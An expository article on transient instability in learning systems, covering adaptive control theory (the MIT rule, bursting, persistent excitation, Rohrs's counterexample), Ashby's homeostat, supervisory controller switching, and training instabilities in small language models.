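# Transient unpredictability of learning systems before their behaviour stabilises

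## What a learning transient is, and why proofs of convergence allow it

A learning system changes its own rule of behaviour while it operates. Examples include a motor controller that retunes itself as the load changes and a language model during training. Such systems often behave erratically at first and settle later. Engineers call this early behaviour a *transient*. It lasts from the start of learning, or from a disturbance, until the behaviour enters a stated band and stays there. The definition includes the band because a wider band makes the same transient shorter.

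The problem goes back at least to the early 1950s, when engineers began to design self-adjusting autopilots for high-performance aircraft. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) quotes the Swedish control engineer Karl Johan Åström, who said those years had a "lot of enthusiasm, bad hardware and nonexisting theory". Researchers have since developed the theory, but much of it concerns where a learning system ends up, and it often establishes much less about what the system does on the way there.

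### A fast process and a slow one

Two things change at once in a learning system. The *state* is what the system is doing now, such as the speed of a motor or the position of a robot's legs. The *parameters* fix how it will respond later: the settings of a controller, or the weights of a neural network. States usually change fast and parameters slowly, and each drives the other. Åström (1989), in *Adaptive Control*, wrote the pair as two coupled equations, which in the simplest schemes come to this:

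- rate of change of the state = A(θ) · state + B(θ) · outside signals
- rate of change of θ = γ · φ · e

Here θ stands for the parameters, e for the error, φ for the signals that describe how the error depends on the parameters, and γ for the speed of adaptation. When θ is fixed, the first equation is linear and standard methods solve it. When θ changes, the product of φ and e makes the system nonlinear. The number of equations also grows quickly, and a second-order system with four unknown parameters already leads to ten differential equations. Åström simplifies the analysis by holding the parameters fixed, computing the average of φ·e over time, and then letting the parameters change according to that average. The theorems that justify this method require a small γ, so that the parameters change much more slowly than the other variables, though Åström reports that it often works for larger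 values too.

In control engineering, the *plant* is the system being controlled, and an *adaptive controller* is a controller that adjusts its own parameters using measurements. *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, shows this arrangement as two loops, one for ordinary feedback and one for adjusting the parameters. When the second loop disrupts the first, violent oscillations can start after long quiet periods, which is called bursting.

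Machine learning has its own names for the same parts. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which a learner chooses actions. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, and a *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a given state under a given policy. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by raising the probability of actions that earned more reward. *Gradient descent* moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and the *learning rate* sets the step size, as γ does in control. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much chance affects the results. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training.

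*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, taken over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, and it is zero when the two agree. Some recipes for training language models by RL penalise KL divergence from the starting policy. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) notes that current recipes for tasks with checkable answers mostly leave this penalty out.

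*Overshoot* is the amount by which a signal passes its target, and *settling time* is how long the signal takes to enter the chosen band and stay there. *Convergence* means a system approaches a fixed behaviour as time goes to infinity. *Stability* means a system that starts near its target remains near it. A *temporary instability* is a period in which signals or errors grow and then recover. Engineers usually prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and never increases along the system's path.

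### What a convergence theorem leaves open

Berger and colleagues begin with a controller simple enough to solve by hand. The plant has one output, y, which the controller should bring to zero. Set one positive constant in their equations to 1, and the plant obeys

dy/dt = a·y + u,

where u is the controller's input and a is a number the designer does not know. If a is positive, the output grows exponentially when left alone. The controller pushes back in proportion to the output, with u = −k·y, and any fixed gain k above a would do the job. Since nobody knows a, the controller raises k for as long as the output differs from zero:

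dk/dt = y².

The theorem guarantees that, for every value of a and every starting point, y goes to zero and k settles at a finite value.

The proof's central equation also gives the size of the swing. The sum y² + (k − a)² never changes, so if k starts at zero, the sum stays at y₀² + a². At the start, most of it may come from the second term, the squared gap between the gain k and the unknown a. As k climbs towards a, this term shrinks and y² grows by the same amount. The output peaks at √(y₀² + a²) when k equals a, and only then begins to fall.

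A numerical example shows how little the theorem excludes. With y₀ = 1 and a = 10, the output climbs from 1 to about 10 at time 0.3 and stays below 0.1 from time 0.83 on, while the input peaks at about 131. With a = 1,000, the output peaks at 1,000 and the input at about 1.3 million, and the theorem still holds. It rules out endless growth and endless oscillation, but it sets no upper limit on the peak, because the peak depends on a, which the designer does not know. A designer who knew that a was at most 10 could calculate a limit, but the theorem does not assume that knowledge.

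Brian Anderson, a control theorist, made the same complaint in 2005, using a motor as his example. He remarked that a theorem that all signals stay bounded and converge permits a current of a megaampere in a 10-watt motor. The theorem would still hold because a megaampere is finite, but the motor would burn out long before the current came down.

The same reasoning applies beyond the example's crude controller to model-reference adaptive control, a standard method in which the controller adjusts itself until the plant follows a model of the desired behaviour. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives the method's Lyapunov function as a sum of two terms, one for the tracking error and one for the distance between the controller's parameters and the ideal ones. The adjustment rule makes the sum fall, but not necessarily each term, so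 the tracking error may grow for a while as long as the parameter error shrinks by at least as much. The initial sum bounds the tracking error, but it includes the initial parameter error, which is again unknown. Faster adaptation gives that term less weight and so tightens the bound in theory, but for controllers that work in discrete time steps, as digital ones do, rigorous proofs typically require slow enough adaptation or other safeguards.

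The parameters also may not converge even when the output does. Berger and colleagues add a bounded disturbance to the simple plant with a = 0, chosen so that the output still goes to zero. The gain k then grows without limit, so the controller responds more and more strongly to the same output, but this can't be seen from the output alone.

*Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, a 2006 paper that proposes a controller with guaranteed transients, says these gaps had limited the use of adaptive control. It lists high-frequency or large-amplitude control signals, large errors and slow convergence during the transient, and cites an earlier example in which the output tracked its target very badly before the ideal convergence set in. Although the paper uses these problems to argue for its own controller, they are consistent with the algebra above.

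### Stability first, or the best policy first

Control theory and reinforcement learning (RL) both deal with systems that learn to act, but they have different priorities, which Vernade and colleagues trace to each field's origins. Control engineers worked on physical machines, so they put stability and safety before optimality. RL researchers worked largely in simulators, where a learner can fail millions of times without doing damage. RL usually scores a policy by its expected reward, so two training runs that end in the same policy get the same score, even if one wrecked the simulated robot a thousand times along the way. According to Vernade and colleagues, standard actor-critic algorithms, in which one network acts and another estimates the value of its actions, seek the best policy without considering performance during learning. Safety requirements can be included in the reward, but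 the learner may still violate them while it learns.

They also qualify the criticism. A learner that mostly takes the actions it currently rates best tends to improve its performance early, many RL papers report performance during training, and a growing literature on safe RL offers guarantees for the learning period. The contrast is more about what researchers in each field ask for than what they achieve. Even classical model-reference control, which was built around stability, has guarantees that are mainly about behaviour in the limit, by their own account.

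RL theory does have a measure of performance during learning, called *regret*. It is the sum, over all steps, of the value of the best fixed policy minus the value of the policy in use. Of two learners that both converge to the best policy, the one that performed poorly for longer has the larger regret. But because regret is a sum, one ruinous step can add as much to it as a thousand slightly poor ones, so a low regret does not protect the 10-watt motor either.

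### Recovery, collapse and changed behaviour

Whether a bad stretch counts as a transient depends on what follows it. Papers on neural networks often use "collapse" whether or not the run recovers. In the stricter usage, a *collapse* is a sharp loss of performance from which the run does not recover unaided. A run may also neither recover nor collapse, and instead settle into behaviour that differs from what it showed before.

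A model can lose and fully regain accuracy on one task while its overall error keeps falling, which makes the episode easy to miss. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a small language model with 160 million parameters on a task that asks which of two names completes a sentence. Accuracy fell below chance early in training and then recovered. Meanwhile, the model's general prediction error on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint measured, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. Speech models can fail and recover faster. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), three models broke down just after fine-tuning began, but the instabilities were temporary despite the paper's title, and the models were already recovering by step 10.

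*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports both temporary failures and one that lasted until training ended. The paper trained language models that pass their input repeatedly through the same layers, with a gate that controls when they stop. The four runs differed in one training coefficient. In three of them, the gate soon began stopping the model after the first pass almost every time, so the model rarely looped. Two of the three had recovered by about step 1,000. The third was still stuck when its training ended at step 2,267, which is too early to call the failure permanent. Its loss at step 2,000 was 2.38, compared with 2.36 and 2.39 for the recovered runs. The loss therefore showed no sign of a failure, and the run could equally be described as having settled into changed behaviour.

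*Linger and Lose* (2026) reports a clearer case of collapse in language models that store their weights in very few bits. Some runs lost more than half of the knowledge capacity they had reached. Testing recovery required returning collapsed checkpoints to a learning rate known to be safe, so any recovery was assisted.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* studied settled change by training small models with RL for 5,000 steps. In two of its artificial test worlds, the first 300 steps made the models' preferences sharper. By the end, some models had stayed sharper and others had partly collapsed, a difference that the first 300 steps gave no reason to expect.

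### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some swings happen because the environment is unknown. In the example from Berger and colleagues, the controller can find a sufficient gain only by letting the output go wrong and learning from the error. Control theorists studied this tension as dual control, in which the controller's actions have to both steer the plant and investigate it. Vernade and colleagues find the same tension in RL, where an informative action may lower performance now and improve decisions later. They add that many adaptive controllers track their target well without ever identifying the plant completely, so incomplete knowledge sometimes does less harm than it seems to. Better prior knowledge reduces this kind of unpredictability directly.

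It helps less when nobody has located the threshold. Åström gives an example with one adjustable gain, whose correct value is 1, and a plant with a small lag that the controller's model leaves out. The command signal is a sine wave. The gain settles under one common adjustment rule as long as the frequency is below 4. At 3.9 it settles at 21.5, and at 4.1 the system is unstable. At frequency 1, Åström's formula gives a gain of about 1.07, so an engineer who tested only slow signals would have found a nearly correct gain and no sign of the instability. Analysis that assumed a perfect model would have misled the engineer, because under that assumption the same rule is stable at any speed of adaptation.

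Neural networks also have such thresholds, and these vary. In *Linger and Lose*, five runs of a 25-million-parameter model collapsed when the falling learning rate reached a value between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. With 50 million parameters, two of three seeds crossed over at 3.8 × 10⁻⁴. The paper treats a higher rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, as safe, so lowering the learning rate, a common remedy for an unstable run, would have moved these models towards their thresholds.

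The remaining source is sensitivity to tiny differences between runs. Two runs with the same data, code and settings can develop differently because of the seed, and one can detect this only by repeating the training. Even then, the experimenter may not be varying the seed that matters. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* repeated the RL stage with new seeds in the same two test worlds. Runs that started from the same pretrained model ended close together, while runs that started from different pretrained models ended apart, so much of what looked like chance in the RL stage was already present in the pretrained model.

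## Finding stability by trial: the homeostat and switching between controllers

The simple controller in the previous section had one gain to adjust, and raising it far enough always worked. Designers often know too little about the plant to rely on this. If they do not know the sign of a connection, for example, a correction that steadies one plant may drive another further from its target. One remedy is to let the machine try different settings and discard those that fail. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built such a machine in 1948 and called it the homeostat. He wanted to explain how a nervous system made of ordinary physical parts comes to behave well in situations it has no inborn response to, such as a kitten's first encounter with a fire.

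### How the homeostat works

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends out a current proportional to the angle between its magnet and the central position. This current flows through coils in the other three units and twists their magnets, so moving one magnet moves the other three.

Each connection has a strength and a sign, and the sign determines which way the current turns the receiving magnet. With some combinations of strengths and signs, the magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others they drive each other outwards at increasing speed, which Ashby calls a runaway.

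A second mechanism changes the connections. Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position gives the connections different values. Ashby took these values from a table of random numbers, so the order of the positions is unrelated to which ones work. The four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. The switch moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet returns within this limit. Once all four magnets stay within their limits, the switches stop and the machine keeps its current connections.

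The 45-degree limits represent the limits on what Ashby calls *essential variables*, the quantities an organism must keep within bounds to survive. An *ultrastable* system changes its own settings when, and only when, its variables reach such limits. An ordinary stable system responds in one fixed way, whether or not that works. Ashby compares the homeostat with an autopilot whose connections to the ailerons have been reversed. The autopilot would increase every roll until the aircraft crashed. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but the growing deviation would make it change its connections until one change levelled the aircraft.

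Ashby recorded such a recovery with a single unit that fed its output back to itself. He reversed the connection by hand, the magnet became unstable, and the first new switch position restored stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed, with no gradual improvement, before the fourth restored stability.

### Why the bad settings have to run

Because the homeostat has no model of its surroundings, it can detect a bad setting only by the deviation that setting causes. The relay does not respond until the deviation is large, so an unstable setting has to push a magnet to its limit before the switch can reject it. A tighter limit would make the swings smaller, but would also reject more settings that were about to bring the magnets back. The length of each trial involves a similar compromise. Ashby notes that a short trial may end before a good setting has had time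 to work, while a long one gives a bad setting time to do serious damage.

A good setting can also fail because of the setting before it. In one of Ashby's diagrams, the third setting has a stable resting point, but the second leaves the system at a point from which the third carries it further out, so the machine switches away from a setting that would have worked from a better starting point.

Whether the swing ends in recovery also depends on the surroundings. Ashby imagines a hidden relay that releases a powerful spring when the magnets pass through a certain position. The homeostat would not steer away from that position, because the deviation shows no sign of the spring before it acts. The search may also start again after it stops. A setting lasts only while the magnets stay within their limits, so if it holds a magnet close to a limit, a small disturbance can set the switches moving.

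### How long the search takes

Ashby knew that his principle guaranteed less than it seemed to, because "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". If a setting has probability q of being stable and the trials are independent, the expected number of trials is 1/q. If a system has N parts that must all be stable at once, and each has probability p of being stable on a given trial, then q = p^N and the expected number of trials is 1/p^N.

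The result changes completely if each part can keep its success while the others continue to search. Ashby compared three arrangements with 1,000 parts, one trial per second and p = ½:

| How the parts become stable | Expected time | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same trial | 1/p^N | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each success kept | N/p | about 33 minutes |
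| All searching in parallel, each success kept | grows with log N | about 11 seconds |

Ashby printed shorter times for the last two arrangements, 8 minutes and half a second, apparently because he multiplied by p instead of dividing. He also treated the parallel time as roughly 1/p, which leaves out the wait for the slowest part. Neither error affects his conclusion. He compared the process to crystal growth, which happens easily when molecules join one at a time but would never happen if billions of them had to fall into place at once.

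The calculation assumes that each part's chance of success is constant and does not depend on what the other parts are doing. The slower growth in the last two rows also requires a part that has become stable to remain so. Neither condition holds in general when parts interact. Ashby gives an example of three variables, each of which returns to zero by itself:

- dx/dt = −x − 2y − 2z
- dy/dt = −2x − y + z
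- dz/dt = x + y − z

Each of the three variables decays when the other two are held at zero, but when all three are free to vary, the system has a mode that grows as e^t. A search that had stabilised the variables separately would therefore have to start again once they were joined.

Ashby also generated matrices of random whole numbers to represent randomly connected systems and tested each for stability. He admitted that the results proved little, but they suggested that large systems assembled at random are rarely stable. The homeostat, in which every unit acts on every other, is therefore close to the worst arrangement for a large search. A machine with fully separate parts would adapt quickly, but it could not represent an organism whose actions have to fit together. Ashby proposed a system whose parts become independent for a while and then interact again. In *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*,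 Battle simulated the original design as a robot's controller and found that adding units increased the time taken. This result agrees with the direction of Ashby's argument but does not test the formula.

### Choosing from a list of controllers

Control engineers now work on a narrower version of the problem. The designer prepares N candidate models of an unknown plant and pairs each with a controller that stabilises that model. A higher-level program, the *supervisor*, connects one controller at a time and monitors the output. A controller built for the wrong model may destabilise the plant. Classical theory shows that a suitable supervisor makes the system stable in the long run, but does not establish how long the search lasts.

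*Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, March 2026) calculates bounds for the search itself. Its algorithm runs one controller for a fixed number of steps, called an episode, while adding a random probing signal to the input. Two tests then score the controller. The first estimates the plant's initial state from the first few outputs, uses the controller's model to predict the last output, and fails the controller if the prediction is too far off. The second checks whether the plant responds to the probing signal as the model predicts, which catches controllers that keep the plant stable but have the wrong model. Both tests subtract the estimated effect of the state left over from the previous episode. This addresses the difficulty in Ashby's diagram, where a bad starting point counted against a good setting.

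The algorithm first tries every candidate once. It then chooses the controller with the highest total of average score and a bonus, which is larger for controllers that have had fewer trials. After a preset number of episodes, it commits to the controller it has used most. The designer can set the probability that this is the matching controller as close to 1 as desired. The number of steps grows as N log² N, compared with N² for the same researchers' earlier method.

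Those guarantees hold for a linear plant that matches one of the models on the list, starts from rest and has Gaussian noise. With the matching controller connected, a fixed number of successive outputs must be enough to reconstruct the state. Any destabilising controller must produce growth of at least a known rate per step, because very slow growth could go undetected in a short test. The candidate models must also respond differently enough for the tests to distinguish them. As these margins shrink, the episodes must be longer.

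### How wrong controllers compound

Each controller inherits the state that the previous one left behind, so the state's growth multiplies across failed trials, while the time they take only adds up. Suppose the state grows 1.5-fold at every step under a wrong controller, and the supervisor tries five wrong controllers for four steps each. The first makes the state about 5 times larger, and all five together make it about 3,300 times larger (1.5²⁰). With ten wrong controllers, the search takes twice as long, but the state grows about 11-million-fold.

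Sun and Jadbabaie's bound shows the same compounding. It limits the total squared size of the state to a constant C₀ times the total squared disturbance during the search, plus a similar term for the time afterwards. C₀ grows as exp(O(N log(N/δ))), where N is the number of candidates, δ is the allowed probability of failure and O(·) hides a constant factor. If that factor were 1 and δ were ignored, C₀ would be N^N, which is 10¹⁰ for ten candidates and about 10²⁶ for twenty. These figures only illustrate the growth, since the actual values depend on the plant.

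An upper bound does not show that regret this large is unavoidable, so Sun and Jadbabaie cite a lower bound from *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020). For every control method, there is a linear system on which its regret is at least 2^(c·L), where c is a positive constant and L measures the size of the system, including its number of state variables. This holds even if the method observes the whole state, uses random choices and faces no noise. The result assumes that the method starts without a stabilising controller, must learn in a single run without resets, and cannot practise on a simulator beforehand.

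The proof uses a system with d state variables whose next state is A·x + u, where x is the current state, u is the input and A is a matrix of random numbers. If the controller knew A, it could choose u = −A·x and bring the state to zero in one step. Otherwise, it can learn A's effect only in directions that the state or the input has already taken. During the first d/8 steps, many directions remain untried, and the controller cannot cancel the part of the state that keeps moving unpredictably into them. With high probability, the squared length of this part at least doubles at every step. With 800 state variables, it reaches at least 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, within 100 steps.

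The exponent here is the size of the system, whereas Sun and Jadbabaie's exponent contains the number of candidates, N. A supervisor with a short list of models also starts with much more information than Chen and Hazan's learner, which has no list. Chen and Hazan's theorem therefore shows that the cost of controlling an unknown unstable plant can be exponential, but not that it must be exponential in N. Sun and Jadbabaie suggest a possible improvement, which is to compare each episode's output with all N models instead of only the connected controller's model. One bad trial might then rule out several candidates.

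Chen and Hazan also give a method whose regret comes close to their lower bound. It applies inputs so large that the response to each one far exceeds the effects of everything before it, uses the responses to calculate a stabilising controller, and then brings the state back down. The swing is a transient in the strict sense because the system recovers, but it recovers partly because a linear model never breaks, however large its state becomes. When they wrote, it was still an open question whether a method could achieve similar regret without such large inputs.

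### When the worst case applies

Sun and Jadbabaie reply that C₀ describes a very conservative case where the supervisor connects all the destabilising controllers consecutively. They expect this to be exceedingly rare because the selection rule strongly favours the matching controller. The state does grow much less when a good controller runs between the destabilising ones. If a good controller that halves the state at every step ran for four steps after each wrong controller in the example above, each pair of trials would shrink the state to about a third of its previous size, and the state would never exceed about 5 times its starting size.

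The reply is weaker for the opening round, when the algorithm tries every candidate once in list order, regardless of the scores. If the matching controller is last, as many as N − 1 destabilising controllers may run before it. One trial also doesn't always expose a bad controller. A destabilising controller fails the stability test with a guaranteed probability of at least 2/5, so it could pass three times in a row with a probability of up to about 22%.

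Sun and Jadbabaie also simulated an unstable plant with an unknown gain between 1 and 40, using 21 candidates. They gave the plant a large initial state and started the search at the opposite end of the list from the correct model. Their algorithm produced a smaller transient than a classical supervisor, mainly because they added a rule that disconnects a controller as soon as its prediction error crosses the threshold. In the worked example, dropping each wrong controller after two steps instead of four would reduce total growth from about 3,300-fold to about 58-fold. The simulation is encouraging evidence for early stopping, but it covers only one scenario, for which they tuned both methods. Their theorem also assumes fixed-length episodes.

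Prior knowledge can remove the exponential cost. In Chen and Hazan's setting, a controller already known to stabilise the plant is enough, because it keeps the state bounded while the learner experiments. A designer with a list of models can look for such a controller in advance by calculating how each of the N controllers would behave with each of the N models. If one controller stabilises every model, the supervisor can start with it. Resets also help, by preventing one trial's growth from carrying over to the next. If the plant in the worked example returned to its starting state after every trial, each wrong controller would still make the state about 5 times larger, but the growth would not compound to 3,300-fold.

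## When adaptation interferes with the system being controlled

A supervisor does damage when it connects a controller that would destabilise the plant by itself. A controller that adjusts its parameters continuously can make the system unstable even if every setting it passes through would be safe if held fixed, because the settings keep changing.

Trouble usually starts when the controller's parameters change about as fast as the plant responds, or when the data no longer determine the parameters. In the first case, the plant is still responding to old parameter values when the controller uses the resulting error to correct new ones, so the correction arrives late and may push the wrong way. In the second, many parameter values fit the data equally well, so the controller's estimates can drift to dangerous values without causing any error. To guard against late corrections, engineers try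 to make the parameters change much more slowly than the plant responds, which they call *separation of time scales*, but this does not prevent drift.

### The MIT rule

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised one of the earliest adjustment rules in the late 1950s, and it still carries the institute's name. Take a plant with a known shape of response but an unknown gain kp. The controller multiplies the command r by an adjustable gain k, and the output y should match the output ym of a reference model:

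- plant: y″ + a·y′ + b·y = kp·k·r
- model: ym″ + a·ym′ + b·ym = km·r

Each dash means one differentiation with respect to time. Engineers write the shared response as 1/(s² + as + b), where s stands for differentiation. The right setting is k = km/kp, but the designer does not know kp.

The MIT rule applies gradient descent to the squared error. With e = y − ym, it moves k against the slope of e²/2:

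dk/dt = −g · e · ∂e/∂k,

where g is the adaptive gain. If k were constant, y would settle to k·(kp/km)·ym, so ∂e/∂k would be (kp/km)·ym. The ratio kp/km is an unknown constant, and a designer who knows its sign can absorb it into g. The rule becomes dk/dt = −g·e·ym. The derivation treats k as a constant, although the whole purpose of the rule is to change it.

That contradiction does no harm while k moves slowly. To find out when it does, hold the command at a constant R. The model's output settles at km·R/b, and absorbing 1/b into g as well gives dk/dt = −g·km·R·e. Differentiating the plant's equation once and substituting this rate gives

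e‴ + a·e″ + b·e′ + g·km·kp·R²·e = 0.

By the standard test for equations of this kind, the error grows when g·km·kp·R² is greater than a·b.

With a = b = 1, km·kp = 1 and g = 0.5, the left side of the condition is 0.5 at R = 1. This is below 1, and each cycle of the error is about 28% as large as the one before. At R = 1.5 the left side is 1.125, and the error grows by about 20% per cycle. If k were fixed, a 50% larger command would only make the output 50% larger. Here k adapts, and the same increase makes the system unstable because the command enters twice, once through the plant's response and once through the update.

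At the boundary, R = √2, the error and the gain oscillate at frequency 1, the plant's natural frequency, so the two time scales coincide. A tenfold smaller g would keep the system stable up to about R = 4.5, but would slow the correction. At R = 1, the error would take about 19 time units to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7), compared with about 6 with the original g.

### How bursting happens

Slow adaptation does not help when the data stop carrying information. Suppose the plant is

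dy/dt = −c·y + b·u,

with b and c unknown. The controller keeps estimates b̂ and ĉ and chooses its feedback so that, if the estimates were right, any deviation would die away as e^(−d·t). It uses u = −k·y + m·r, with k = (d − ĉ)/b̂ and m = d/b̂.

When the command is constant and the output has settled, b·u = c·y. Any pair of estimates with b̂·u = ĉ·y fits these data perfectly, so the data fix the ratio b̂/ĉ at b/c but not the size of either estimate. Small amounts of noise can push both estimates up or down together, and nothing corrects the drift. The drift does not show in the output or the input, because for any nonzero b̂ the formulas for k and m hold the output exactly at the command, and the input does not change.

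What changes is the plant's response to the next deviation. Under feedback, a deviation evolves as e^(p·t), where p is the *pole* of the closed loop, and it dies out only if p is negative. The true pole is

p = −(c + b·k) = −c − b·d/b̂ + b·ĉ/b̂ = −b·d/b̂,

since the fixed ratio makes b·ĉ/b̂ equal to c. Let b = c = 1 and d = 5. With correct estimates the pole is at −5, as intended. If both estimates drift down to 0.1, it moves to −50, so deviations die out even faster and the controller seems to have improved. (In a real plant, small lags would probably make so strong a feedback unstable already.) If noise then carries the estimates across zero to −0.1, the pole is at +50. A deviation of one millionth reaches size 1 in 0.28 time units.

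The growth supplies the missing information. In the steady state, u and y were equal, so the estimator could learn only that b̂ should equal ĉ. During the burst, the wrong feedback changes u by 51 for every unit of change in y, and the output grows at a rate of 50 times its deviation. This adds the equation 51·b̂ − ĉ = 50, and the only solution with b̂ = ĉ is the true one, b̂ = ĉ = 1. An estimator that reacts quickly enough corrects itself, and the controller then steadies the plant. The signals become constant again, so the drift can restart.

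Each burst is a temporary instability from which the system recovers. But its behaviour never stays within the band permanently, so under the strict definition the transient never ends.

Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* shows that bursting can occur without noise, using an example with a constant target. The plant has one coefficient, θ₀ = 1.5, and a constant offset a that the controller's model omits. At the resting point, the output equals its target of 1, but the estimate of θ₀ is too high by a. This resting point is stable for a = 0.9. With the same settings, Åström's equations give a stability limit of about a = 0.95, above which the output swings back and forth across the target by growing amounts. Once the swings are large, the offset is small by comparison, so the model is nearly correct and the estimate moves towards 1.5, which steadies the plant. With the correct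 estimate, however, the output misses its target by a, so the estimate moves back towards the unstable resting point.

Sensor noise produces less regular bursts, because adaptation feeds it into the controller's parameters. Åström studies the simplest version, a variable that decays to zero at a noisy rate. It always comes back, but its distribution has fat tails. If the noise in the rate has strength 1 and is independent of the other noise, an excursion twice as large is only about eight times rarer, whereas in a normal distribution an excursion of four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of two. Above a strength of 2 the variance is infinite, so a record of past excursions, however long, gives no reliable estimate of their typical size.

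### Persistent excitation and its substitutes

*Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules out drift. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which in the bursting example are u and −y. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number δ such that, for every unit vector v in parameter space, the integral of (v·φ)² over any window of length T is at least δ. This means that an error in any combination of parameters must keep showing up in the data. Constant operation in the example fails this condition because u − y stays at zero, so an equal error in both estimates never shows up.

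The obvious remedy is to add a small varying signal to the command, at the cost of disturbing an output that was on target. But designers often have little control over the signals that reach an adaptive controller, as Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, points out. He also proves that a small disturbance is no protection without excitation. The proof works by construction:

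1. Choose any wrong parameter value θ′ from the set the controller allows.
2. Keep the signals varied but so small that the true parameters and θ′ predict outputs that differ by less than the permitted disturbance.
3. Let the disturbance equal that difference. The plant now behaves exactly as if θ′ were true, and a good estimator converges to it.
4. Raise the signals to full size in the direction where θ′ is most wrong.

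The prediction error then jumps to roughly the size of the signals times the distance between θ′ and the truth. A smaller disturbance does not shrink this jump, because smaller signals in the second step compensate for it. This worst-case result assumes a disturbance designed to mislead the estimator, which ordinary noise would rarely match. It covers a wide class of estimators, since the main requirement is that they find the right answer when the data are clean and informative.

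Tsakalis demonstrates the effect in a simulation that alternates between 85 time units of small commands with a disturbance of at most 0.5 and 15 units of a larger command with no disturbance. During the small commands, the estimates drift to values that put the pole of the undisturbed plant at +4. The output bursts each time the larger command begins, and the bursts do not disappear as the cycle repeats.

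He compares several remedies on this plant. A *dead zone* stops the updates whenever the disturbance alone could explain the error. It cuts the bursts considerably but leaves a larger error in the active phases, with a peak close to 2 for a command of 1. A *set-membership* estimator tracks all parameter values consistent with the data and a known bound on the disturbance. Its error in the active phases settles at about 0.2. Combining ordinary gradient updates with a rule that moves the estimates back whenever they leave this set works best. The later bursts are then small, and the error goes to zero in the active phases.

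Even the combined method goes through a first burst much like the unprotected controller's, because the data have ruled out very little by then. When Tsakalis reversed the order of the phases, there was no large early burst, but the final set of admissible values was much larger. As with Ashby's homeostat, some of the useful information came from the failure. The remedies also assume that the plant does not change. If its true parameters change during a quiet phase, the data do not reveal the change, and Tsakalis proves that a dead zone cannot prevent the burst that follows.

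### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable from any starting point. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's *relative degree*, which roughly measures how sluggishly the plant responds to very fast inputs. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) that no real plant meets this assumption, because every physical system has fast dynamics that the model leaves out. Their counterexample became the best-known challenge to the field. A corrected version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, appeared in 1983, followed by the journal paper in 1985.

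The designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1). The true plant is

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

and the extra factor dies out about fifteen times faster than the part the designer knows. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller uses u = ky·y + kr·r and adapts both gains, starting from ky = −0.65 and kr = 1.14. With the gains held at those values, the loop is stable.

Rohrs and colleagues then applied the command 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t). The output and the gains grew steadily at first, and then the system became violently unstable. They had chosen 16.1 radians per second because the controlled plant lags by 180° at that frequency, so its output falls when it should rise. The update multiplies the error by a signal of the same frequency and integrates the product. The product of two sine waves of equal frequency has a constant part unless they are exactly a quarter-cycle apart,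 and the integral of a constant grows without limit, so a bounded error can make the gains arbitrarily large. At 16.1 radians per second, the inverted response also feeds the error back with the wrong sign, so the error grows with the gains.

The system did not become unstable with a similar command at 8 radians per second, where the lag starts at 133°. The plant's equations suggest this is because the lag at that frequency drops below 90° once ky falls below about −3.8, and the update then begins to push in the right direction. At 16.1 radians per second, the lag stays at 180° for every negative ky at which the loop is stable.

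Disturbances caused a slower failure. With the command at zero and a constant disturbance of 3.0 on the measured output, the output seemed to settle, but ky kept falling until the loop became unstable. The update is then dky/dt = −y², where y is the measured output. Berger and colleagues' simple controller uses the same rule with the opposite sign convention. Its growing gain did no harm because the plant had no hidden lag, but the loop in Rohrs's example becomes unstable once ky falls below about −17. A sinusoidal disturbance of 0.5 at 8 radians per second produced the same drift.

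### Did the general conclusion follow?

Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1982 that none of the algorithms they had considered could be used with confidence in practice, because they were very likely to become unstable. Anderson replied that such a general conclusion did not follow from the example.

The 1983 corrections affect how far the disturbance results can be relied on. The original paper reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. After other researchers found errors in the simulations, Rohrs and colleagues used disturbances of 0.5 and 3.0 instead. They maintained that any persistent disturbance would eventually cause instability, but found that the time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left at the output. By that rule, a disturbance a million times smaller takes about 10¹² times as long. The drift is real, but a small disturbance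 may not cause instability within the machine's lifetime.

The sine-wave command is also an unusual test, because at 16.1 radians per second the reference model passes only about 18% of the command's amplitude and the designer's model of the plant is badly wrong. Rohrs and colleagues accept that limits on the command would remove this problem, and they base their argument on disturbances, which no designer can rule out.

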